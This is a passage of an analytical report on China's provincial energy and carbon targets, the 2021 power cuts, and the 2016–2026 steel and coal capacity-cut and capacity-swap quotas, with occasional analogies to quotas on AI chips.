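| Level 2 | Level 3 | Henan, Gansu, Guizhou, Shanxi, Heilongjiang, Liaoning, Jiangxi |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | Hubei |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Jilin, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Hainan, Chongqing |

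Hubei's odd result probably reflects its rapid recovery from the lockdown of early 2020. A fast-growing economy can become more efficient and still use too much energy in total.

The nine provinces at level 1 for intensity also faced a freeze. In any city where intensity had risen, officials had to stop reviewing new projects with high energy use and high emissions for the rest of 2021, so those projects could not start. Major projects in national plans were exempt. The provinces had 20 working days to send the NDRC a list of the cities affected. Because the freeze applied city by city, a city whose intensity had not risen was not penalised for its neighbours' results. Hubei did not face a freeze because exceeding the total alone did not trigger one.

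### What caused the power cuts of 2021

The barometer appeared in mid-August. Within weeks, factories across much of the country were losing power, and many people blamed the energy targets. S&P Global (2021) concluded that the targets were more likely the trigger than the underlying cause of a crisis that had been building for months.

The targets contributed to the power cuts. Ten provinces had a level 1 alert for at least one target. The NDRC required them to take corrective action, and they cut power, especially to energy-intensive industry. Guangdong and Jiangsu, which had level 1 alerts for both targets, together have more than a fifth of China's industrial capacity. The NDRC added to the pressure on 16 September, when the plan that gave provinces more flexibility also tightened approval for projects using more than 50,000 tce a year and halted lending to energy-intensive projects that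 did not meet its requirements.

But China was also running short of coal. Industry was using more electricity as the economy recovered from the pandemic, coal prices were at record highs, and power stations in coastal regions had only about ten days' supply. Power stations paid market prices for coal, while the state largely controlled what they could charge for electricity. Once coal became expensive enough, they lost money on each unit they generated and had a reason to generate less. S&P Global therefore recommended letting electricity prices reflect the cost of fuel.

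Looking at who lost power helps separate the causes. A province trying to meet an energy target can shut down smelters and cement works and leave homes alone, but when the grid is short of electricity, operators may have to cut off whatever they can. Homes in Jilin lost power that September although the province was at the mildest alert level for both targets, so a shortage of generation is the better explanation there. The targets probably mattered more in Guangdong and Jiangsu, though both provinces also had little coal to spare.

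The power cuts can't be cleanly divided into those caused by the quotas and those caused by the coal shortage, because the NDRC tightened its controls partly to save fuel before the winter. Still, the quotas can't have caused the coal shortage, and abolishing them would not have ended it. The problem with the quotas was that they gave provinces a reason to cut factories' power just when factories were already losing it for other reasons. In 2010, the energy targets alone had been enough to cause blackouts.

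Many provinces had missed their intensity targets that year because the economy was growing quickly and heavy industry was leading the recovery. The NDRC could have adjusted the targets for this, as it did later when it let faster-growing provinces raise their caps.

### Why carbon replaced energy

An energy target counts energy from coal and wind equally. That was reasonable in 2006, when China got most of its energy from coal and saving energy nearly always meant burning less coal. As wind and solar power grew, a province could miss its energy target while doing what the government's climate policy required.

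Guangxi's energy use rose between 2016 and 2020. Li and colleagues estimate that it missed its energy intensity target, yet its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by 2%, while those of most provinces rose. By 2020 it got 26% of its energy from non-fossil sources, compared with a national target of about 16%. Beijing, Chongqing, Hainan, Qinghai and Sichuan also used more energy and emitted less over the period.

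Carbon emissions equal energy use multiplied by the carbon released per unit of energy. If a province uses 10% more energy but cuts the carbon released per unit by 15%, its emissions fall by 6.5%. A carbon target counts both changes, whereas an energy cap counts only the increase in energy use and penalises the province for it. Ma Jun, who runs a Chinese environmental research institute, told Patel that the switch gives renewable energy more room to expand while tightening control of fossil fuels.

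By 2024, exemptions had already removed renewable power and feedstock from the energy targets, so the targets were close to a limit on burning fossil fuel. Replacing them with carbon targets therefore changed less in practice than it might seem. Unlike the energy targets, carbon targets distinguish coal from gas, which releases much less carbon for the same energy. They also give officials less reason to prevent waste of clean energy. Li and colleagues argue that saving energy still matters, because a country that uses less energy needs to build fewer wind farms and power lines.

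### The 2026 assessment rules

In April 2026 the Party and the State Council issued new rules for assessing provinces on carbon, beginning with their results for 2026. The rules cover provincial Party committees as well as governments. The Party's Central Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, oversees the assessment, and the NDRC carries it out. The department is now involved from the start, whereas under the older scheme the NDRC scored governors and the Party then decided how to use the scores.

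Each province has to meet targets for five "control" indicators:

1. total carbon emissions
2. the reduction in carbon intensity
3. total coal consumption
4. total oil consumption
5. the share of energy that comes from non-fossil sources

Nine further "supporting" indicators cover areas such as energy saving, transport and buildings. pv magazine (2026) reports that a pass-or-fail system has replaced scoring by points. A province that meets all 14 targets is rated "excellent". One that misses any control target, or at least three supporting ones, is "unqualified", and the rest are "qualified".

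A province therefore can't make up for burning too much coal by building more wind farms. But it also fails just as badly for exceeding its coal limit by 0.1% as for missing all five control targets. Once a governor is sure to miss one target, the grade gives him no reason to meet the other four. A governor very close to a limit has a strong reason to adjust the figures, as companies apparently did in the first energy-saving scheme. To deter this, the rules impose an automatic "unqualified" grade for serious falsification and punishment for those responsible. They also require the NDRC to make spot checks or hire outside auditors.

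A province that fails has 30 working days from receiving its result to send the Party leadership and the State Council a written plan that lists corrective measures and sets a deadline for completing them. If it misses that deadline, officials may summon its leaders for a formal talk. Only serious neglect of duty brings harsher punishment. The results are an "important reference" in decisions about leaders' careers, so the Party can still promote a governor whose province failed. The NDRC can take natural disasters and other emergencies into account when it proposes a grade.

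Under the rules, each province proposes its own targets in an action plan, with a five-year figure and yearly figures for every indicator, based on the national goals. The NDRC reviews the plan, considering the province's industries, energy mix and natural resources, and the central leadership approves it. This resembles the bargaining of 2006 and 2011 more than the caps of 2016, which the State Council issued in a single table. Provinces again have a reason to start by proposing easy targets, and there is again no published formula for judging their proposals. For this reason, MERICS thinks the rules might achieve less than promised.

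### How a 12.4% cut became 17.7%

A month before the new rules came out, the government changed the reported result of the old target. Its plan for 2021–2025 had called for an 18% cut in carbon intensity. The annual figures it published during that period added up to a cut of 12.4%, according to *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026), and in September 2025 the environment minister acknowledged that the target was proving difficult. In March 2026 the government reported a cut of 17.7%, just short of the target.

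The published figures imply that the economy grew by about 30% over the five years. With a 12.4% cut in carbon intensity, emissions would have grown by about 14% from their 2020 level (0.876 × 1.30 ≈ 1.14). With a 17.7% cut, they would have grown by about 7%, or about half as much.

The government had changed which emissions it counted. The old measure covered all use of fossil fuels, including as feedstock, but left out carbon dioxide from other industrial processes, such as heating limestone to make cement. A footnote in the statistics bureau's latest annual report suggests that the new measure includes these process emissions and excludes feedstock. Both changes improved the reported figures, because cement production had fallen by 30% as construction slowed, while the chemical industry, the main user of feedstock, had grown quickly.

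Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new result from published data:

| Item | Change in yearly emissions, 2020–2025 (million tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|
| All fossil fuel use, as in the old measure | +1,430 |
| Less cement production | −300 |
| More carbon stored in plastics and other products | −100 |
| Burning of waste plastic, and metal production | +60 |
| Expected change under the new measure (after rounding) | +1,070 |
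| Change implied by the official 17.7% | +690 |

About 380 million tonnes of CO2 remain unexplained. The figures would add up if chemical products had locked away extra carbon equivalent to 500 million tonnes of CO2, but Myllyvirta estimates that growth in major products accounts for only about 110 million tonnes. Turning coal into plastics releases most of the coal's carbon during production, so feedstock should not all be counted as carbon that stays in the product. He concludes that the official figure omits some emissions, either deliberately or because of poor monitoring.

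This is somewhat uncertain because the government has not published its method and Myllyvirta had to estimate several of the items himself. Ryna Cui, a co-author of Li and colleagues' study, agreed that the change was unclear but said limited data made its effect hard to verify. Her larger criticism was that China had used one definition to set the target and another to measure progress, which leaves room for manipulation. That criticism holds whatever the missing 380 million tonnes turn out to be. Including process emissions is a sensible improvement, but the government could have introduced it with the next target and reported the old one by the old method.

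China had already redefined energy intensity in the same way when it exempted feedstock and non-fossil energy, so the official result for 2021–2025 is weak evidence of whether it met its 13.5% target as first written. A country with a compute allowance could similarly redefine "AI chip" whenever it was about to exceed its limit. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the country to report under the original definition until the end of each period.

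The provinces were also behind on their carbon targets. Li and colleagues estimate that 26 of the 30 provinces they studied had not reached their 2025 targets by 2023, and that 16 of those 26 were unlikely to reach them in time.

### Provincial limits without a national one

The new measure also makes it easier to reach the next target, a 17% cut in carbon intensity by 2030. Myllyvirta told Patel that China could meet this target under the new definition even if emissions rose by 3% to 6%, whereas the old definition would have required emissions to fall by about 2%.

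As of September 2026, China had set neither an absolute cap on emissions nor a national carbon budget, according to *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), the research group where Myllyvirta works. The government has promised that emissions will peak before 2030 and wants coal use to peak by 2030, but it has not given a level for either peak. It plans to cut power stations' emissions per unit of electricity by more than 10%, but if electricity generation grows by 5% a year, a 10% cut would still let their total emissions rise by about 15%. Myllyvirta thinks China may still set a national cap before 2030.

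The 2026 rules nonetheless require every province to have a target for its total emissions. In 2016 anyone could add up the provincial energy caps and see that they exceeded the national cap, but there is no national emissions total to compare the provincial carbon targets with. If the provinces all propose generous limits and the NDRC accepts them, each can meet its target while national emissions keep rising until the end of the decade.

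## Dividing the steel and coal capacity cuts

The energy quotas limited how much more energy a province could use. For steel and coal, the State Council went further and told provinces to close existing mills and mines. It issued a document for each industry in February 2016.

In document 6, on steel, it ordered a cut of 100 to 150 million tonnes in yearly capacity over five years. China could make about 1,127 million tonnes of crude steel a year and in 2015 made 804 million, or 71% of that, according to official figures in Kawabata and Yin's *中国鉄鋼業における過剰能力削減政策* (2020). Li Xinchuang, the head of a steel-industry planning institute, called 80% a reasonable rate in a Xinhua report reprinted by TISCO (2016), a state-owned steelmaker. At that rate, making 804 million tonnes would take 1,005 million tonnes of capacity. China had 122 million tonnes more than that, and this excess is close to the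 middle of the range for the ordered cut.

In document 7, on coal, the State Council (2016) aimed to close about 500 million tonnes of capacity within three to five years and to have another 500 million "reduced and restructured", largely by merging mines. Lian Weiliang, a deputy head of the NDRC, said at a State Council briefing (2016) that about 300 million tonnes of the second half would also close, making 800 million in all. The government's plan for the industry, summarised in Xinhua's *China to cut 800m tons of coal capacity annually by 2020* (2016), also added 500 million tonnes of cleaner coal and projected that output would still rise, from 3.75 billion tonnes in 2015 to 3.9 billion in 2020.

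Both documents restricted new capacity because earlier closures alone had failed. China closed 95 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity between 2011 and 2015, yet its total capacity kept rising. Document 6 banned any net addition, so a company could build a new furnace only to replace old ones. Under document 7, officials stopped approving new mines for three years, except necessary ones that replaced a larger amount of old capacity.

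### Which plants had to close

Document 6 set standards for pollution, energy use, product quality, safety and technology, and a steel plant that failed any of them was supposed to close. In most cases the owner had time to fix the problem first. A mill that used too much energy per tonne had six months, with a possible extension of three. One that made substandard steel or broke the safety rules had to stop production and had six months to fix the problem.

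The technology standard allowed no such delay. Owners had to shut and dismantle blast furnaces of 400 cubic metres or less, and converters and electric furnaces of 30 tonnes or less. Makers of induction-furnace steel had to close at once. An owner that could not dismantle a furnace straight away had to cut off its water and power, remove the drive machinery, seal the furnace and publicly promise not to restart it.

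Under document 7, officials had to suspend unsafe coal mines and stop mines from producing more than their approved capacity. An inspection plan for the same campaign also required local officials to check coal companies' energy use per tonne against the national norms by the end of June 2016.

In steel, the size limits are the easiest of these standards to check, but closing the equipment that fell below them did not remove nearly enough capacity to meet the target. Kawabata and Yin examined lists of the equipment that Hebei, the largest steelmaking province, closed between 2016 and 2018. More than 90% of the closed ironmaking capacity came from blast furnaces above the 400-cubic-metre limit, and all of the closed steelmaking capacity came from converters above 30 tonnes. Officials had run out of illegal furnaces and were asking companies to give up legal ones. Qianxi, part of the steel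 city of Tangshan, had no illegal furnaces but still had to close 700,000 tonnes of capacity, so it closed equipment at Jinxi Steel.

When choosing which legal furnaces to close, officials generally picked those that were smaller, older or dirtier than others nearby. No published rule determined the choice, and companies bargained over it. A mill owner who had met every standard therefore couldn't know whether his furnaces would be closed.

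### From a national total to named furnaces

Provincial governments were responsible for the mills and mines in their territory, and the agency that supervises central state-owned companies was responsible for those companies' mills and mines. Each had to propose a total cut, a figure for each company and a timetable. Zhou Changyi of the MIIT said at the August briefing that the steel figures were then passed back and forth between the levels of government several times. In June 2016 the provinces signed commitments that named the companies and the equipment to be closed, so almost half the first year had passed before the division was final.

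This was much like the bargaining over energy targets in 2011, but the result was more specific. A governor who had promised to cut energy intensity by 17% could decide later how to do it, while one who had promised to close a particular furnace had to close that furnace. Lian also said that plants with advanced technology had no closure quota, backward plants had to close, and a certain proportion of those in between should close. This gave companies a reason to get their plants classed as advanced.

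The government published no formula for the provincial quotas. Kawabata and Yin cite a study by Greenpeace and Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy, which found that the quotas were based on existing capacity and did not account for local demand, transport or efficiency. Hebei, Shandong and Jiangsu together pledged to cut 81.6 million tonnes of steel capacity, more than half the national total. The national target for 2016 was 45 million tonnes, of which Hebei planned to cut about 8 million, Liaoning 6 million and Guangdong 3.07 million.

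Guangdong's list for that year, which the steel news service Kallanish translated in *Guangdong completes 2016 capacity elimination goal*, covers 14 companies. Five of them show the kind of plant on it:

| Company | Equipment closed | Capacity (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Heyuan Dongyuan Yuanshun Iron & Steel | Two 50-tonne electric arc furnaces | 420,000 |
| Shaoguan Ruyuan Sanbao Lasi | Six 12-tonne induction furnaces | 400,000 |
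| Shaoguan Qujiang Hongfeng Industrial | Three 20-tonne induction furnaces | 300,000 |
| Shaoguan Hongfeng Special Steel | One 15-tonne electric arc furnace and three 6-tonne induction furnaces | 250,000 |
| Qingyuan Liannan Chuangfa Metal Processing | Two induction furnaces | 20,000 |

Twelve of the 14 companies had only induction furnaces, which accounted for 2.4 million of the 3.07 million tonnes. Official statistics mostly left out their steel, so closing them could hardly reduce the province's recorded output. Guangdong's output in the first ten months of 2016 was 35% higher than a year earlier, almost entirely because state-owned Baosteel had opened a large new steelworks at Zhanjiang.

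The capacities on the list are also rough. Ten of the 14 are exact multiples of 100,000 tonnes. Sanbao Lasi's furnaces hold 72 tonnes in total, and its listed yearly capacity is about 5,600 tonnes for each of those tonnes. Hongfeng Industrial's furnaces hold 60 tonnes, and the equivalent figure is 5,000. Officials probably estimated what the furnaces could make.

By the end of 2016 the central government had made clear that closing induction furnaces did not count towards the steel target, and it rejected the figures of several provinces that had included these closures. Yet Guangdong later appeared among the provinces that exceeded their steel targets. Either it had also closed other plants, or the ruling came too late to affect its result for that year.

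Even with these faults, naming the equipment made the quotas much easier to check, because an inspector could visit a site and see whether the furnace was still there. Officials also kept using the furnace inventories that provinces filed with their plans. Under the government's 2026 rules on replacement plants, an owner can build in exchange for closing an old furnace only if that furnace is in the 2016 inventory or was built legally afterwards. Furnaces closed to meet a quota don't count. A government that wanted to reduce computing capacity would similarly benefit from making a dated inventory of chips and their locations before deciding who had to give up what.

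### The fund for displaced workers

The central government set aside 100 billion yuan to help provinces and central state companies close plants, mainly by supporting workers who lost their jobs. The money could cover severance pay, unpaid wages, or pensions and living allowances for people who retired early. Document 6 also barred companies from carrying out a plan for their workers until a workers' congress or the whole workforce had discussed and passed it.

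According to LexisNexis's summary, the finance ministry gave out 80% of each year's money as a basic award and kept 20% for provinces and central companies that exceeded their quotas. When the ministry paid the provinces their first 27.6 billion yuan in May 2016, 韩 and 申 (2016) reported for Xinhua that the basic award depended on how much capacity a province had to close, how many workers it had to place and how hard its circumstances were. After the end of the year, inspectors checked the closures and the workers' placements, and provinces that had closed more than their quota received a bonus set as a percentage of their basic award.

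A province with a large closure quota received a larger basic award, whereas a hard energy target brought nothing in return. The bonus for exceeding a quota partly offset this advantage, because a low quota was easier to exceed.

The fund also rewarded early closures. According to the NDRC's *国家发改委10月份定时定主题新闻发布会实录* (2016), the rate was high in the first year, which encouraged local governments to close more plants, and sooner. Provinces that fell behind schedule could lose money. The government needed an incentive like this because, as Lian explained, many companies had planned to leave their 2016 closures until the last quarter, and some until December.

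By August the fund had paid out 30.7 billion yuan. The government later said that 700,000 workers had been moved in 2016, or about 44,000 yuan per worker. In Hebei, 468 million yuan paid for placing 11,061 workers, or about 42,000 yuan each. These sums are modest for people losing a job in a town with one large employer.

Provinces had some freedom in passing the money on. Shanxi, the leading coal province, gave nearly 1 billion yuan to six state-owned companies that had promised to close 10.6 million tonnes of coal capacity, according to Xinhua's *Gov't awards coal, steel producers for cutting production* (2016). The largest award, 312 million yuan, went to Datong Coal Mine Group for a cut of 3 million tonnes, or 104 yuan a tonne. The average for all six companies was a little over 90 yuan.

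Private companies could also get money, but on worse terms than state companies. Under Guizhou's rules for closures after September 2018, a private company received a flat payment of at most 140 yuan per tonne of steel capacity or 1.2 million yuan per coal mine, so a mine with a capacity of 300,000 tonnes would get no more than 4 yuan a tonne. If the payment was too small, the private company and the local government still had to look after the workers, whereas a state company could ask for more, case by case.

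There was a reason to favour state companies, which usually had more workers and found it harder to dismiss them. The Development Research Center of the State Council (2016), a government think tank, noted that private steelmakers had more flexible employment and worried more about their debts and investments. A fund for placing workers could do little to ease those financial worries.

### What the first year's figures counted

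The closures started slowly. By the end of July 2016 China had met 47% of its steel target for the year and 38% of its coal target. In Toh's *China's Directive on Steel and Coal Capacity Cuts Worries Local Officials* (2016), an NDRC spokesman said that some local officials worried about growth and jobs, and that rising steel and coal prices had made them less determined to make the cuts. The NDRC and other ministries summoned officials from the 12 provinces that were slowest to cut coal capacity, and from late August ten inspection teams toured the country.

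The State Council reported that China cut 65 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2016, against a target of 45 million, and 290 million tonnes of coal capacity, against a target of 250 million, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). Yet China made slightly more steel in 2016 than in 2015.

Feng's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working* describes a February 2017 study by Greenpeace and Custeel, which found that 72% of the 85 million tonnes of steel capacity cuts China announced for 2016 came from plants that had long been idle. Of the 24 places that had to cut steel capacity, 14 closed only idle plants. Meanwhile, steel prices recovered and companies restarted other furnaces, so the country's working capacity rose by more than 36 million tonnes.

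Bai and Butterworth, analysts at the commodities consultancy CRU, objected to that last figure. Steel companies had shut about 60 million tonnes of capacity on their own initiative in late 2015, when prices were very low. Because they had not dismantled it, CRU still counted it as capacity, so restarting it in 2016 did not add to the total. CRU estimated that the government's programme actually eliminated 67 million tonnes in 2016, and that total capacity fell by about 60 million tonnes after allowing for new plants such as the Zhanjiang works.

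The two studies disagree less than this suggests. The table lists their figures alongside an estimate by Liu Zhenjiang of the China Iron and Steel Association, whom Tan quotes in *Why Chinese steel output is up despite capacity cuts* (2016). The last column is derived from the other two.

| Source | Steel capacity closed in 2016 (million tonnes) | Already idle | Working until closure (million tonnes) |
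|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace and Custeel | 85 | 72% | 24 |
| CRU | 67 | 66% | 23 |
| Steel association (official target only) | 45 | 74% | 12 |

Greenpeace and CRU both imply that China closed between 23 and 24 million tonnes of working capacity, about 2% of its total. If working capacity still rose by 36 million tonnes, restarted and new furnaces must have added about 60 million, roughly the amount CRU thinks companies had shut in 2015. So the main dispute is over whether a furnace its owner has switched off still counts as capacity.

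CRU's definition is the right one for a quota on capacity. Xu Zhaoyuan, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, likewise argued that any plant that might reopen should count as effective capacity. But Greenpeace's figure is a better guide to whether the programme would reduce pollution or steel exports in 2016. CRU itself estimated that about two-thirds of the closed capacity was idle.

### Why idle plants closed first

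Suppose a county has to close 1 million tonnes of capacity. It has a working mill of that size, which employs 2,000 people and pays tax, and an idle one, which does neither. Closing either would meet the quota, so the county will close the idle mill. Its officials can then report that they met the quota in full, even though output hasn't fallen.

Provinces had plenty of idle capacity to close. In 2015 China had 323 million tonnes of unused steel capacity, more than twice the maximum that the government wanted to close in five years. Some of this was spare time at working mills, which couldn't be dismantled separately, but much of it was whole furnaces. The bonus made matters worse in the first year by rewarding provinces for exceeding quotas they could meet so easily. Tan adds that officials improve their chances of promotion by exceeding targets.

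The fund weakly discouraged closing idle mills instead of busy ones, because part of the basic award depended on the number of workers to be placed. An idle mill has few workers, so closing it earned a smaller award. But closing an idle mill also cost far less, which was probably what mattered to the county.

Closing idle plants had some effect, because when prices recovered in 2016, owners could not restart the furnaces they had already dismantled, though they did restart others. The size of the effect depends on how many of the dismantled furnaces were fit to run again, which neither study establishes. An NDRC inspector warned that cuts would be harder in 2017 because the idle plant had gone. By 2018 China was using about 90% of its recorded steel capacity, so a further cut would have reduced output.

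A quota on AI chips would encourage the same response. A company that had to give up 10,000 chips would start with broken ones and old ones it no longer used, unless the quota accounted for how much computing each chip could do.

### Who bore the cuts

Private steelmakers closed more than their share of capacity, especially in 2017. They made roughly 54% to 56% of China's steel in 2015 but, by Custeel's count, accounted for 59.7% of the capacity closed in 2016 and 80% in 2017. The rules did not mention ownership, but they favoured large furnaces, which state companies were more likely to have.

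Kawabata and Yin compare how the two groups fared:

| | State companies, 2015 | State companies, 2018 | Private companies, 2015 | Private companies, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 389 | 312 | 6,243 | 3,228 |
| Profit as a share of sales | −4.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Debt as a share of assets | 72.0% | 64.1% | 61.3% | 61.8% |

State companies went from heavy losses to healthy profits, while almost half the private companies disappeared from the statistics. The closures can't explain all of this. Demand for steel recovered strongly in the same years and would have raised profits anyway. Many of the private companies in the count only rolled or processed steel, so they had no furnaces for the government to close. The figures are totals for each group, so they don't show how companies that lost furnaces fared against similar companies that kept theirs.

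State companies' debts fell partly because of a separate effort to rescue or break up "zombie" companies, which stayed in business only through subsidies and new loans. Wuhan Iron and Steel merged into Baosteel. Bohai Steel, a group owned by the city of Tianjin that owed 287 billion yuan, went through bankruptcy, and a private company, Delong, took over its steel business. These cases removed a lot of debt but little capacity, because the new owners kept most of the furnaces running. Meanwhile, profitable private mills had to close furnaces that were legal but small, although a furnace's size shows little about how well its owner runs the business. Kawabata and Yin conclude that the process did not reliably keep the best plants and close the worst, and their evidence supports that.

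The private companies that survived still did well. Between 2015 and 2018 the private share of steel output rose from 54% to 59%, partly because some private mills were expanding without the government's knowledge. The government had also wanted the ten largest steelmakers to produce 60% of the country's steel, but their share rose only from 34.3% to 34.7%.

By 2018 officials had evidently noticed some of these problems. In that year's steel work plan, *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点*, they told provinces to focus on zombie companies and not to spread quotas evenly. In 2019 the NDRC told provinces to treat state and private companies alike.

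The coal mines that stayed open gained from higher prices at their customers' expense. Coal output fell by about 10% in the first eight months of 2016, partly because of a separate limit on mines' working days, and the benchmark price at the port of Qinhuangdao rose by 180 yuan a tonne. The NDRC acknowledged that the closures were an important cause of the price rise, along with a hot, dry summer that increased demand for coal-fired power. By September some power stations and steelworks were running short, and the government was telling selected mines to produce more.

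The effects on rich and poor regions are harder to measure. Hebei closed 39 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in three years, a quarter of the national total. A closure could be especially costly for a poor city because of the lost tax. 席, 梁 and colleagues found that when cities' share of value-added tax fell, they promoted industries with too much capacity, since these paid a lot of that tax. The fund gave extra weight to places in difficulty, but three of the four provinces that earned the bonus for steel were rich coastal ones, where a laid-off worker could more easily find another job. The four were Zhejiang, Guangdong, Fujian and inland Jiangxi, according to China Daily's *Nine capacity cut champs to be rewarded* (2017). Experts quoted in the article thought that less developed areas needed more help.

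### The totals to 2020

By the end of 2018 China had cut more than 150 million tonnes of steel capacity and 810 million tonnes of coal capacity, meeting its 2020 targets two years early, according to the NDRC's *关于做好2019年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019). In a 2020 notice, the NDRC declared the targets for total cuts fully met and turned to improving the remaining plants.

For steel, the reported cuts do not match the official capacity figures. The last column below subtracts each year's cut from the capacity recorded in 2015:

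| Year | Reported cut (million tonnes) | Official capacity at year-end (million tonnes) | Capacity implied by the cuts (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | 1,127 | 1,127 |
| 2016 | 65 | 1,073 | 1,062 |
| 2017 | 55 | 1,037 | 1,007 |
| 2018 | 35 | 1,027 | 972 |

The government reported a net cut of 155 million tonnes, but official capacity fell by only 100 million. Kawabata and Yin traced the difference to steelmakers outside the national steel association, most of them small and private. The association's members reported 148 million tonnes less capacity in 2018 than in 2015, while other companies reported 48 million more, even though net additions were banned. Statisticians also raised their figure for 2017 steel output by 39 million tonnes, all of it from non-members. Officials had probably discovered mills missing from their records. Some of those mills may have existed in 2015,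 in which case capacity fell by more than 100 million tonnes, but companies may also have built some later despite the ban.

None of these figures includes induction furnaces, another 140 million tonnes of which the government says it closed in 2017.

The government had also underestimated demand. It had expected China to use 650 to 700 million tonnes of steel in 2020, but the country was already using about 870 million in 2018. Officials still kept to the original closure target, which made hidden capacity more profitable. For most of 2019 recorded output was higher than recorded capacity, and that November the government ordered the provinces to count their steel plants again.

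## Capacity-swap quotas

While provinces were closing mills to meet their quotas, steelmakers could still build new furnaces through capacity swaps. The swap ratio is how many tonnes of old capacity a company must retire for each tonne of new capacity. At 1.25:1, a company that retires 2.5 million tonnes of yearly capacity may build 2 million.

Swaps affected far more of the industry than the closures did. The plans that provinces published between 2016 and 2024 covered about 430 million tonnes of new steelmaking capacity, roughly two-fifths of China's total. Zhang Longqiang, who heads a metallurgical standards institute, gave the figures to Economic Daily. Companies were to retire about 470 million tonnes in return, three times the official total for the closures.

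### A swap step by step

MIIT's 2021 rules set out the procedure, and the version now in force changes the terms more than the steps:

1. The company finds old capacity that qualifies, which means a furnace from the 2016 inventory or a newer legal one. Besides furnaces closed to meet a quota, the rules exclude any closed with a subsidy, induction furnaces that made illegal steel, obsolete equipment, foundries and ferroalloy plants. Capacity belonging to a "zombie" company doesn't qualify until the company has been through restructuring or liquidation.
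2. It works out how many tonnes the old and new furnaces count for. Ironmaking and steelmaking need separate swaps, so a company can't retire a steel converter to build a blast furnace.
3. It applies the swap ratio for the region and type of project.
4. It sends a plan to the industry department of the province where it wants to build. The plan lists every furnace on both sides with its size and capacity, and gives dates for construction and dismantling.
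5. The province checks the plan, if it likes with the help of an engineering consultancy, and posts it online for at least 20 working days. If no objection stands, the province confirms the plan in a second notice. When the old furnace is in another province, that province checks and publishes the transfer too.
6. The company builds the new plant. The old furnace may keep running in the meantime, but its owner must dismantle it, so that it can't restart, before the new plant begins production.
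7. The province compares the finished plant with the plan. If they differ, the plant may not open until the company has put things right.

The old furnace must be demolished before the new plant can open, which helps the regulator. A company that has spent billions of yuan on a new plant loses money every day it stays closed, so it has a strong reason to finish the demolition. Public notice also helps, because rival steelmakers know which furnaces exist and gain if a false claim is rejected.

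### Turning furnaces into tonnes

An old furnace counts for the capacity recorded in the 2016 inventory. For furnaces built since then, and for all planned ones, officials read the capacity from a conversion table. It goes by the volume of a blast furnace, which makes iron, and by the batch size of a converter or electric furnace, which makes steel. Some of the entries are:

| Furnace | Size | Rated capacity (tonnes a year) | Tonnes a year per unit of size |
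|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 420 cubic metres | 500,000 | 1,190 |
| Blast furnace | 1,000 cubic metres | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Blast furnace | 2,500 cubic metres | 2,130,000 | 852 |
| Blast furnace | 5,800 cubic metres | 4,630,000 | 798 |
| Converter | 100 tonnes | 1,150,000 | 11,500 |
| Converter | 300 tonnes | 3,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Electric furnace | 100 tonnes | 750,000 | 7,500 |
| Electric furnace | 220 tonnes | 1,800,000 | 8,182 |

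For sizes between two entries, officials interpolate.

MIIT assumes that a small blast furnace makes more iron per cubic metre than a large one. Suppose a company has five blast furnaces of 420 cubic metres, which the inventory lists at 500,000 tonnes each. If it retires all five, it gives up 2.5 million tonnes of capacity and, at a swap ratio of 1.25:1, may build 2 million tonnes. In the table, that corresponds to a single furnace of 2,350 cubic metres. The company's official capacity falls by 20%, although the new furnace has 12% more volume than the five old ones combined.

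The table has some basis, since large furnaces generally make less per cubic metre. But the rating is an average, and a well-run new furnace can exceed it. If this furnace made as much per cubic metre as the table assigns to a 1,000-cubic-metre furnace, it would produce 2.35 million tonnes.

A regulator that let AI companies swap old chips for new ones would need a conversion table too. It would have to update the table with every generation of chips, because chips change faster than blast furnaces do.

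### When a smaller plant makes more steel

Swaps limit capacity, so what happens to output depends on how hard the company worked its old plant and how hard it works the new one. The company in the example could end up in any of these positions:

| Old furnaces | Old output (million tonnes) | New furnace | New output (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All running at full capacity | 2.5 | At its rating | 2.0 | −20% |
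| Running at 70% of capacity | 1.75 | At its rating | 2.0 | +14% |
| Two of the five idle | 1.5 | At its rating | 2.0 | +33% |
| Running at 70% of capacity | 1.75 | 10% above its rating | 2.2 | +26% |

Call the swap ratio r, and let u be the share of its rated capacity that a plant actually produces. Output rises after a swap if

u (new) ÷ r > u (old)

Under a 1.25:1 swap ratio, a new plant running at its full rated capacity makes more than the old plant it replaced if the old one ran below 80% of capacity. The average plant ran at 71% in 2015, so replacing it at 1.25:1 could easily have raised output. At 1.5:1, the threshold falls to 67%, and replacing the same plant would have lowered output slightly.

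Old furnaces can exceed their ratings too, and when they do, a swap cuts output by more than the ratio suggests. But companies choosing what to retire, like counties filling closure quotas, tend to pick the plant they need least. *China Reconsiders Capacity Swap Program* (2024), from the American steel-technology association AIST, quotes He Jianhui, an analyst at a Chinese futures company, who told Bloomberg that the programme had "actually led to growth" because mills often replaced outdated plants with bigger ones. Zhang Longqiang makes the milder claim that swaps reduced capacity on paper, but that better technology and higher productivity helped to keep the industry oversupplied.

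### Four sets of ratios

The first ratios date from 2014, according to Caixin's *China's new steel rules test limits of industrial decarbonization* (2026), and MIIT wrote detailed rules for applying them in 2015. It has since replaced the rules three times:

| Rules | Regions with bad air pollution | Elsewhere | With capacity gained through a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 1.25:1 | 1:1 | No discount |
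| 2018 | 1.25:1 | Anything above 1:1 | No discount |
| 2021 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 | 1.25:1 in polluted regions, 1.1:1 elsewhere |
| 2026 | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 |

In *China's 'Green Steel'*, Xu describes the 2018 rules as limiting a new mill to less than 80% of the capacity it replaced. This limit, equivalent to the 1.25:1 ratio of old to new capacity, applied in the polluted regions. Elsewhere, a token reduction was enough.

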